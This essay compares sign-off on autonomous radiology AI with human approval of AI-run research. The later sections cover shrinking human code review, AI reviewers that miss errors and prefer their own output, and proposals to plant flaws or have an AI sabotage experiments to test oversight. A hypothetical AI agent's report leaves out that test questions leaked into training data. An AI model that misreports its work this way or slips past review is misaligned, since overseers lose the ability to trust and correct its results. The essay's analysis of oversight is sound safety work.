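In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the RSNA asked the FDA to wait before creating a route to market for autonomous radiology AI. In their letter, described in Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that algorithms often performed poorly on new groups of patients and that nobody had a reliable way to ensure the algorithms stayed accurate. The societies wanted assistive AI to come into wider use first, so that its safety could be documented under supervision.

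They did support one autonomous use, in which software would look for signs of chronic disease on scans taken for other reasons. For example, it might find osteoporosis on an accident victim's scan and notify the care team. A radiologist would still read the scan, so a miss by the software would leave the patient no worse off.

The societies have changed their positions little since then, as the College's AI practice parameter and the RSNA's opposition to Harrison.ai's petition show. Individual radiologists disagree more openly. At the RSNA's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha and Warren Gefter, both of the University of Pennsylvania, debated whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Jha called the chest X-ray a "data point", like a white blood cell count. Jha said radiologists needn't confirm each X-ray, just as pathologists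 don't confirm each automated count. For portable X-rays, which technologists take at the bedside, he wanted AI to determine whether the patient's tubes and lines are in place, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and whether there is a pneumothorax.

Gefter replied that current models weren't accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. He cited a report that described an artificial hip on a chest X-ray. He also said autonomous AI would need continuous, real-time detection of declining performance, which didn't exist. But he accepted AI for narrow tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays, or screening for tuberculosis where the disease is common and doctors are scarce.

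The comparison with blood counts is persuasive for some X-rays. A laboratory can test its analyzer every day on a sample with a known count, and a doctor who orders a blood count wants a specific set of numbers. Similarly, a patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every day to answer the same few questions, so Jha's list could cover most of what the doctors need. The list would not have been enough for the man with chest pain, because the AI would have reported his pneumothorax but not the nodule in his other lung, which none of the three questions covered.

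Eun Kyoung Hong, who judged the debate, thought both men had a point. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, she says generative models aren't ready to sign reports, because they still invent findings and nobody has settled who is responsible for their misses. When she compared four models, the rate of unsupported statements ranged from 5% to 55%. In an informal poll by the meeting's daily bulletin, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha.

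Part of Hong's objection doesn't apply to ChestLink and Vara's software, because they don't write open-ended reports on abnormal images. Vara's certificate, which came nine months after the debate, also partly addresses Gefter's point about monitoring, because a notified body has accepted such a system. However, Vara's announcement gives no figures on how quickly ATMON detects a fault.

### What takes the place of a signature

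| | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Vara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | One disease, one camera, adults with diabetes and no diagnosed retinopathy | Upright, frontal chest X-rays of adults | Mammograms from organized screening |
| What goes to a human | Positive results, and patients whose photographs remain unusable | Every X-ray the program isn't confident is normal | Every mammogram that isn't clearly normal |
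| Checks on the whole system | Operator training; a plan for judging software changes | A trial period before launch; daily summaries | ATMON |
| Who answers for errors | The maker reimburses clinics that follow the label | Unsettled | Not stated |

MedImaging describes a trial period in which the hospital first runs ChestLink on old X-rays to see how many it could safely clear. Radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff then check the program's reports on new patients before it reports alone.

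The only decision these products make alone is that no further examination is needed. None can send a patient for treatment without a human examining the patient or the images. This limits the harm from false alarms, but it makes missed disease hard to discover because no radiologist sees the images the software clears.

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of cleared chest X-rays. This could work for ChestLink, because one cleared X-ray in 13 showed some abnormality in the Danish test, so a sample of a few hundred would reveal a pattern. Random checks would be far less useful for mammograms, because at the rate in PRAIM, a radiologist would have to read about 5,800 cleared mammograms to find one cancer. Screening programs would do better to link their records to cancer registries and check which women diagnosed with cancer the AI had cleared, even though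 the results would come a year or two late.

Liability is the least developed substitute for a radiologist's sign-off. The instructions for radiology AI typically make the professional who uses it responsible for the decision. Nash and colleagues find this hard to apply when no professional has looked at the image.

An indemnity like the one for IDx-DR would settle who pays for the AI's mistakes, and a company could estimate the cost. Suppose the AI misses a cancer in one of every 6,000 mammograms it clears, and one in ten of those misses leads to a payment of $344,000, roughly the US average for radiology claims. The company would pay about $6 per cleared mammogram, which a screening program could compare with what it pays radiologists to read one.

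## Why the predicted replacement of radiologists did not happen

Few hospitals let AI report scans without a radiologist. Ten years ago, several prominent people expected AI to take over much of radiologists' work by now.

### What the forecasters said

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, made the best-known prediction at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Quartz (2023) also quotes his qualification, "It might be 10 years". *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him repeating both estimates and comparing radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

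Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about the software from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on how accurate the software would become. He knew much less about how many scans doctors order, what else radiologists do and what the law allows, which also affect whether to stop training them.

In *Predicting the Future*, the physicians Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) similarly forecast that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists" in "years, not decades". They reasoned that radiologists mostly interpret digital images, which a hospital can feed straight to an algorithm that never gets tired. They expected other kinds of diagnosis to take longer to automate because the right answer is often unclear, whereas radiology has yes-or-no questions such as whether a tumor is malignant.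 Such questions are more typical of mammography than of chest X-rays.

As evidence, they cited the 2008 English trial in which one reader with detection software found about as many cancers as two readers without it. But a year before their article, Lehman and colleagues had found that such software didn't help US radiologists find more cancers.

Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, told The Economist that a radiologist might be easier to replace than their executive assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*. The radiologist Eliot Siegel called it "silly" to expect replacement within 20 years and correctly predicted that there would be more radiologists (RSNA, *Not So Elementary*, 2016).

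### Ten years later

Hinton's longer deadline has now passed, and the US has a shortage of radiologists. Diagnostic radiology programs offered a record 1,208 residency positions in 2025, according to Works in Progress. By the same count, they offered 1,239 in 2026 and filled 98% of them (AuntMinnie, 2026), although Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that the number of applicants fell.

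Works in Progress puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over that decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a newer figure of $571,000 for 2025, 9% more than in 2024, so the $520,000 probably describes 2024.

In March 2026 a radiology job board counted 4,333 open listings, and employers took an average of 130 days to fill a position. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* counted 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023, so there was about one listing for every nine radiologists.

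Hinton's advice would have made the shortage much worse. If US programs had stopped admitting residents in 2017, no new radiologists would have finished from 2022 onward, because training takes about five years. At roughly 1,100 graduates a year, the country would now have about 5,500 fewer radiologists, a loss of about one in seven.

Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency positions in 2020, because many thought the career too risky. By 2024, the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

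Hinton's prediction about accuracy did much better. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* (2026) credits him with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds physicians. This is fair for specific tasks. The chest X-ray program that outperformed most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment dates from 2019, well within his five years. For complete reports, AI at best roughly matches radiologists on chest X-rays. In the large study of AI-written reports, reviewers judged that the AI had missed something slightly more often than radiologists had. There is much less evidence for CT and MRI, where one exam can contain hundreds of images.

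### Narrow tools that work worse at new hospitals

A program that detects one disease can't replace the radiologist reading a scan that might show any of hundreds of diseases. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology AI models but only a minority of US imaging, according to Works in Progress. Wachter describes a sales demonstration in which a program found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the neighboring bone. The company's representative said the program hadn't been trained on that bone.

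A program's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points when it reads images from another hospital. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because the metal leaves bright streaks on the scan.

Such tools may even add work. Wachter cites a 2024 study of 6,726 radiologists in China, in which the burnout rate was 20% higher among those who used AI than among those who didn't. The study wasn't randomized, so burned-out radiologists may have been more likely to start using AI.

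Breast screening is a good test of this explanation because radiologists there also look for one disease. If narrowness is the main obstacle, replacement should start with mammograms. This happened to a degree in Sweden, where AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial reduced the number of readings by nearly 37,000. In the US, most clinics have no second reader to replace, and federal rules require a physician's name on every mammogram report. Narrowness therefore doesn't explain why American radiologists still read every mammogram, though it does explain why AI hasn't taken over most of radiology.

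### Work away from the images

Hinton says in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that he didn't know enough about what radiologists do. He based his idea of the work on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

The usual evidence that the job is broader comes from a study that Yee (2013), in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*, describes. In the fall of 2012 an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours. They spent their time as follows:

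| Activity | Share of the workday |
|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 36.4% |
| Deciding how technologists should perform requested scans | 12.7% |
| Personal time | 7.1% |
| Everything else, including teaching, meetings, consulting other doctors and image-guided procedures | 43.8% |

A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that teaching and procedures inflate the last row, since not all radiologists do them and nobody expects AI to take over procedures soon. The reader added that meals don't belong in the total. The researchers had excluded interventional radiologists, who specialize in procedures, but still counted procedures performed by other radiologists. Removing personal time raises the share spent on images only to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours* gives a different estimate, in which tasks other than reading and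 reporting take up to 44% of the day, leaving at least 56% for reading and reporting.

Neither figure can explain why demand for radiologists grew. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need about two-thirds as many radiologists by the Vancouver figure and less than half as many by the newer one. Many jobs involve little except reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, 49.3% of openings at radiology groups owned by private equity firms require no physical presence. A radiologist working from home can phone a surgeon but can't perform a biopsy. If other duties had protected radiologists, these remote jobs should have disappeared first.

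### More scans

Hinton's other explanation is that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it as it gets cheaper or faster. This had happened in radiology before, when hospitals switched from film to digital images. Within a year of the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital were 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more on CT. In US emergency departments that switched, the median time to an X-ray report for discharged patients fell from 76 hours to 38. Americans with insurance had 60% more imaging in 2008 than in 2000, and according to Works in Progress no radiologists lost their jobs.

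However, cheaper reading can't be the main reason imaging grew over the past decade, because reading would have had to get cheaper or faster first. Instead, US patients have waited longer for results since 2014, and many AI tools save radiologists little time. Caseloads still rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez points to an aging population and wider insurance coverage. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* adds defensive medicine and more orders from medical staff who aren't physicians. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that manufacturers use AI to take CT and MRI images faster, which may also have contributed to the growth.

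Elastic demand will matter more if AI starts to save radiologists a lot of time. If software cut their time per scan by a third, imaging would have to grow by half to keep them as busy. If it cut the time by 90%, imaging would have to grow tenfold, and hospitals would run out of scanners and technologists long before that.

### Too few new radiologists

The number of US radiology residency positions rose by 33% between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. But the number of practicing radiologists rose by only 12% between 2010 and 2022, and the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology reports that the share of radiologists who quit the workforce each year also rose, from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. In a workforce of 37,500, that is an increase from about 410 departures a year to about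 940.

A limited supply of radiologists pushes up pay when demand is strong, but it doesn't create the demand. The limited supply also makes the number of jobs a poor test of the prediction. If AI had reduced demand by 5%, hospitals with thousands of vacancies would have advertised fewer positions, and every radiologist would still have a job. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and argues that lower demand would affect wages instead. Wages rose, so AI has probably not reduced demand by much, although wages might have risen faster without AI.

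### What happens where the rules differ

The same post makes a strong case that rules protect radiologists. Their customers can't legally hire anyone else, and a hospital that replaced them would still need them to get paid and would probably be sued. In a random sample of ten AI imaging products, the post's author found none that patients could legally use themselves. Only one had a billing code, and it also required human work.

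One commenter replied that patients were never going to buy these products, and that a realistic replacement would be a hospital taking the scan and sending it to an AI company for the result. The commenter also suggested that such uses may be illegal partly because the software isn't good enough yet. If so, the rules would loosen as the software improved.

If rules were the main obstacle to replacing radiologists, places with looser rules should have replaced them. No country has removed every rule at once, but several have each relaxed one.

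| Setting | Which rule is looser | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chest X-rays in the EU | Device law has allowed ChestLink to report them alone since 2022 | Some Lithuanian clinics act on its results; a Dutch hospital still has a physician validate them |
| Breast screening in Sweden | A trial let AI replace the second reader for most women | Radiologists did 44% less reading but still read every mammogram |
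| US Veterans Health Administration and Britain's National Health Service | Radiologists' salaries don't depend on a fee for each scan | Humans still interpret the scans |
| Tuberculosis screening | Since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over | Software can screen people where there are few radiologists |

Relaxing a rule leads to some substitution, but only for the narrow task it covers, and none of these examples shows a health system that needs fewer radiologists as a result. The European chest X-ray case is the most informative. For four years, companies have had permission for their software to work alone, yet few hospitals use it that way. However, Lithuanian payment rules still require a signature and British radiation rules forbid autonomous reports, so the case is an imperfect test.

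The obstacle to replacing radiologists therefore depends on the task. Software may well be good enough to read a clearly normal mammogram, and rules are a large part of why a US radiologist still reads it. A CT scan of a patient with unexplained weight loss could reveal any of hundreds of diagnoses, as Wachter points out, so for that task the software's limits are probably still a bigger obstacle than the rules.

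### The Katz dispute

Mitchell Katz, a physician who runs the 11-hospital system NYC Health + Hospitals, thinks regulation is already the obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel on March 25, 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, he wanted AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. He asked other hospital chiefs why they shouldn't push New York State to allow this. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer".

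David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, said that when its AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000. About 60 in 10,000 women screened have cancer, so even a program that cleared everyone would be wrong only 60 times in 10,000. Three would still be an excellent result if it included cancers that appeared later, since about 18 in 10,000 women in the MASAI trial developed a cancer between screenings after standard double reading. Lubarsky's figure means little without information on how long the women were followed.

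Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union representing physicians in Katz's hospitals, asked leaders to "value healers over algorithms" and said it would seek clarification from him. The union supports technology that strengthens physicians' judgment without replacing it. In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School said he would choose a plane with two pilots over one flown by AI alone, even if he knew the data.

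Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much replacing radiologists would save. In a talk that AuntMinnie's *ARRS* covered, he said radiologists account for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year. The system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. He also argued that the technology wasn't ready, because it still reports findings that aren't there and hospitals lack the infrastructure to run it.

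Both sides have something to gain, since Katz has a budget to balance and the radiologists have jobs to protect. Katz is right that US rules forbid his proposal, but changing New York's rules wouldn't be enough because federal rules require a physician to interpret mammograms. His plan also goes further than anything in the European evidence. Vara's certificate lets AI clear a mammogram only if it is plainly normal, whereas Katz would have radiologists read only those the AI called abnormal. Women with uncertain mammograms would lose the human reader they have under Vara's system, even though they are more likely to have a cancer that the AI missed.

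### Did the prediction fail or come early?

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has since said he underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* Tripling his original five years would give 2031. In June 2026 he still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases. He said he didn't know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer.

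This revision is reasonable for image analysis but doesn't justify the advice to stop training people. Residents who ignored that advice in 2017 finished around 2022 and found plenty of work. The forecast about jobs within ten years was wrong, and so was Obermeyer and Emanuel's if "years, not decades" meant less than ten years.

The longer-term prediction looks more plausible than it did two years ago. Aidoc expects its drafting tool to cover more than 100 findings, so the argument that AI looks for only one thing is getting weaker. The European certificates show that regulators will accept a result no radiologist has checked. But ChestLink and Vara's software report only normal images, and a radiologist still has to search the image for anything the drafting tools missed. So far, AI has taken over only some of the easiest readings.

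Wachter expects that over several decades, health systems will come to need fewer radiologists, or the same number for far more imaging. That is soon enough to matter to students. Someone who starts a residency in 2027 will finish in about 2032 and, if she practices for the US average of about 35 years, retire in the late 2060s. The shortage of the past ten years is weak evidence of demand in the 2050s. If AI starts to replace radiologists, the first sign will probably be lower pay for remote jobs that consist mostly of reading X-rays, while radiologists who perform procedures are still hard to hire.

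## Whether the model transfers to research done by AI

For decades, radiologists have signed reports that other people or software helped produce. Researchers at AI companies are starting to work similarly. AI runs experiments, writes code or proves theorems, and a named person approves the result and is accountable for it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a chatbot more honest. She gives the question to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. Overnight it writes the code, trains 40 versions of the chatbot, tests them and drafts a report concluding that the method works. She reads the report and approves it. But the report doesn't mention that some of the test questions were also in the training data, so the chatbots may have memorized the honest answers. Like a radiologist whose AI-written draft leaves out a nodule, she has no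 statement about the problem to check, so she will find it only if she looks for it herself.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from a general request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work. Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026. That figure doesn't measure understanding either, because a person can steer an agent by telling it to try again.

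### How the two jobs compare

| Feature | Radiologist who signs a report | Researcher who approves AI work | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One study, often one of 100 similar ones that day | A code change, an experiment or a project lasting weeks | Weakens it, though less for code |
| Known error rate | Second readers disagree with about 3–5% of reports | No accepted figure | Weakens it |
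| Could the signer redo the work? | Yes, from the same images | Often not, for lack of time or expertise | Weakens it |
| Later confirmation | Biopsies, later scans and cancer registries | Immediate for some proofs; for experiments, only if somebody repeats them | Depends on the field |
| License | The law requires one | Anyone may do research | Changes who enforces sign-off |
| Payer | Medicare pays only for a physician's interpretation | Employers and funders rarely pay for a signature | Changes who enforces sign-off |
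| Injured party | A patient who can sue | Often nobody who could trace the harm to one approval | Changes who enforces sign-off |

The license, the payer and the threat of a lawsuit help explain why hospitals keep the radiologist's signature, but they don't help her detect a nodule. A laboratory could check AI work well without any of them, though it would have to choose to. The differences in the first three rows are more serious because they affect whether the check works and whether anyone can tell if it does.

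A radiologist reviews enough drafts to measure how well she checks them. If one draft in 100 contains a planted error, she sees 80 of them in about three months. A researcher who approves five projects a month, one in ten of them with a planted flaw, would need more than 13 years to see as many. Code review is better suited to this kind of test because changes are more frequent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average active developer at one software company was proposing 44 code changes a month by April 2026. If 400 such developers pooled their results, planting an error in one change out of 200 would provide 88 tests a month.

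Error rates depend on what counts as an error, even more for research done by AI than for radiology. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the AI tool OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The error rate was therefore 100% if any nontrivial mistake counts and zero if only a wrong main conclusion does.

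OpenAI released a larger collection of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and by mid-November three of them (0.4%) had been retracted over a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. The percentage includes only errors found within a few weeks.

A radiologist can always set the AI's draft aside and read the X-ray herself, but many people who approve research done by AI can't do the equivalent. The organizers of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, warn in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets authors make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Experts may also stop looking at the work themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

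The researcher studying honesty is somewhere in between. She couldn't redo all 40 training runs herself, but she could rerun one and read a few hundred of the chatbot's answers.

### No license, billing code or plaintiff

If law, billing and lawsuits protect radiologists' jobs, their experience may be a poor guide to AI research, which mostly lacks those protections. The company that employs the researchers also makes the software, and it can generally stop reviewing its own experiments without asking a regulator, an insurer or a customer. Doctors have also long controlled who may do their work, whereas many AI researchers are trying to automate their own.

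If radiology's rules loosen as the software improves, that will be some evidence that AI has become good enough to work alone. There is no such signal in research, because a company can let AI work go unchecked without first proving anything to a regulator.

Works in Progress argues that many sophisticated knowledge jobs resemble radiology because their tasks are varied, mistakes have serious consequences, and people want more of the work as it gets cheaper. It contrasts these jobs with content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Research fits the description of radiology fairly well, so AI may create more work for researchers, at least at first. But a laboratory could hire more researchers for new projects and still have nobody checking the old ones.

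Governments could create a requirement where none exists. Bodkin and colleagues point to rules for certifying people's knowledge in other industries, such as nuclear power and drug manufacturing, but add that those rules cover engineered systems whose principles experts understand well. Nobody can yet fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, so an examiner could test a researcher's understanding of her experiment but not of the model.

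### Code review at a company with a target

Software companies show what can happen to sign-off when the law doesn't require it. Traditionally, another developer reads and approves a code change before it goes live. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked engineers to use AI to complete twice as many changes. They reached the target ten months later, when AI was writing about 90% of changes.

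The total number of changes rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more people writing code. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The last three rows of the table combine the growth in changes with the shares reviewed.

| | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
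| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Total changes, starting from 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Changes with a human reviewer's comment | 39 | 65 |
| Changes with no human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so they hadn't simply become lazier. But the number of changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold. Reviewers approved many other changes without comment, which is as ambiguous as a radiologist's signature on an unedited draft.

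The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. Developers had to undo about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick fix. Human review may not have been catching much in the first place, or these measures may miss the damage. The researchers caution that the measures don't capture all defects or code that will be hard to maintain, and someone has to notice a bad change before anyone can undo it. Radiology's internal peer review has the same weakness, because a low error count can mean that few people are looking.

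Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in public AI projects, using code from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with traceable AI use and by 54% for other changes. Reviewers commented less on both, which suggests that the volume of code matters more than who or what wrote it. Accounts that submit changes in bulk had the least oversight. Humans reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes in the full sample, and only about half even in early 2024.

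AI reviewers could make up for some of this if they catch what people miss, but they may share the weaknesses of the AI that did the work. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models doing research tasks relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro had drafted and then repaired after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, both from OpenAI, found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. OSVerify also runs on leading AI models, so how a reviewer works can matter as much as which model it uses.

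### What a proof checker leaves for people

Mathematics has a kind of checking that radiology lacks. The program Lean checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. If the proof passes, even a famous mathematician's signature would add almost no assurance that the steps are correct.

OpenAI used Lean for its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of elementary particles, exists in a mathematically precise sense. A committee of five experts then examined the work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced, so the committee checked that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

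The first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's work passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier research that the proof depends on. Lean couldn't have detected either problem, because it checks whether a conclusion follows, not whether it's the right conclusion or who had the idea first.

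Fermat's Last Theorem offers a much simpler example of how a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the one announced is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

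Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could wrongly assume that it did.

Checking the statement can also be a large job. A formal proof by the company Axiom classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. A person who approves such a proof has to read much less than the whole proof, but still far more than the one-page draft a radiologist reads.

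People who evaluate AI proofs can judge correctness, exposition and attribution separately. About 30 expert referees did this for the First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), grading AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems without knowing which system had written each one. A single signature wouldn't have shown a reader which of the three the signer had checked.

In safety research, there is often no automated checker that can determine even whether a result is correct. In the study of the honest chatbot, a computer can confirm that the code ran and that the averages are right. It can also search the training data for the test questions, if somebody thinks to ask. But no program can establish that the questions measure honesty, or that a chatbot that passes them will be honest with real users. A formal proof about the chatbot would have the same problem as the Yang–Mills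 proof, because a person would have to decide whether the mathematical definition of "honest" matched what people mean by the word.

### Named human authors

Authorship is the closest thing research has to a radiologist's signature. The *Call for Papers* for STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, requires all listed authors to be human and makes them fully responsible for the contents of their paper. They may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. ITCS, another conference in the field, also restricts authorship to humans.

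An author's name shows who will answer for a mistake but not whether that person understands the paper. STOC therefore requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the presenter must be visible and can't be AI-generated, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

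The video is a better test than a signature, but authors can rehearse it, AI may help them prepare the slides, and reviewers can't use a recording to ask questions the author would rather avoid. Reviewers also don't have to watch it. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every 25-minute video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, which is feasible.

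STOC also limits each author to five submissions. ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, allows 20, or one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. These limits cap the number of papers per author but not the number of authors. STOC still received slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 submissions its organizers had thought likely.

Conferences can enforce such rules because researchers want to publish, much as Medicare can enforce its rules because it can withhold payment. But conferences have no power over work that a company keeps to itself. If the researcher's employer uses the new training method without publishing the study, no conference will ask her to explain it.

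### What a laboratory could copy

Even without a legal requirement, a laboratory could adopt several practices from radiology, such as having the researcher form a judgment before seeing the AI's conclusion. She can't review a month of experiments first, the way a radiologist reads an X-ray, but she could write down in advance which result would convince her and which flaws would make it worthless. When the runs finish, she could read 50 randomly chosen answers before opening the report. This might take an hour, which is little time for a project that used 40 training runs. In radiology, by contrast, reading the image first can use up most of the time the AI saves.

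To test whether that hour helps, the laboratory could give researchers AI reports with planted flaws, such as test questions in the training data or failed runs missing from the results, and count how many they catch. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal to direct an AI to sabotage experiments and see whether a company's oversight systems detect it. They say it mainly tests automated oversight, so the laboratory would have to test its researchers too. It would also need to withdraw each flawed report before anyone relied on it.

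Few projects are alike, so sampling finished work may be more practical than measuring each person's catch rate. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble a thesis defense. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible at short notice. Those people may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Somebody on the team has to understand each important part, and the auditors look for evidence that this person understood it when approving it. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

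If the teams on a fraction f of projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If a quarter of teams would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Even if all 17 audited teams passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

These audits would test whether researchers understand a study, but not whether the study is correct. The researcher could explain every step of her honesty study and still not know about the repeated test questions. To check for such errors, a laboratory would also need someone to repeat a sample of experiments from the beginning without seeing the original conclusions. Radiology's equivalent, a blind second reading, takes a few minutes per scan, but repeating an experiment could take as much work as running it the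 first time.

No laboratory has piloted comprehension audits yet. The audits could turn researchers into scapegoats, though Bodkin and colleagues reply that researchers, unlike the operators in a moral crumple zone, are supposed to understand and control their work. That does little to protect a researcher whose manager gives her 30 projects a week to approve. The proposal also says that a failed audit stops the company's release and may not count against the individual. This protects her better, and it gives the managers who set the workload a reason to reduce it.

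A laboratory could also limit the workload directly. Suppose a proper check of an AI-run project takes four hours. A researcher who did nothing else could approve ten projects in a 40-hour week. If the agents finish 30, the laboratory must find two more reviewers, let the other 20 wait, or decide that some don't need approval. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which work doesn't need approval, and setting targets for how much humans review and how thoroughly. At the company they studied, review became less thorough while the official target counted only finished changes.

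AI work is best suited to going without human sign-off when a machine can check the result or the change is easy to undo. A laboratory might accept any formal proof without further review once a person had confirmed the statement it proves. It might also let AI make routine software updates that pass existing tests. The system doing this work should send anything outside those limits to a person, much as IDx-DR gives no result for blurry photographs. Changes to the safety tests should always go to a person, because an error there could hide errors elsewhere.

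ChestLink and Vara's software report an image autonomously only when they find nothing wrong. A laboratory that copied this rule would let AI approve every safety test that found no problem and send people only the failures, which would be risky. Radiology had some basis for the rule, because radiologists in the PRAIM study had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal and found very few cancers. Without a similar record for its safety tests, a laboratory can't know how often a clean result is wrong, and nobody would have a reason to look at those results again.
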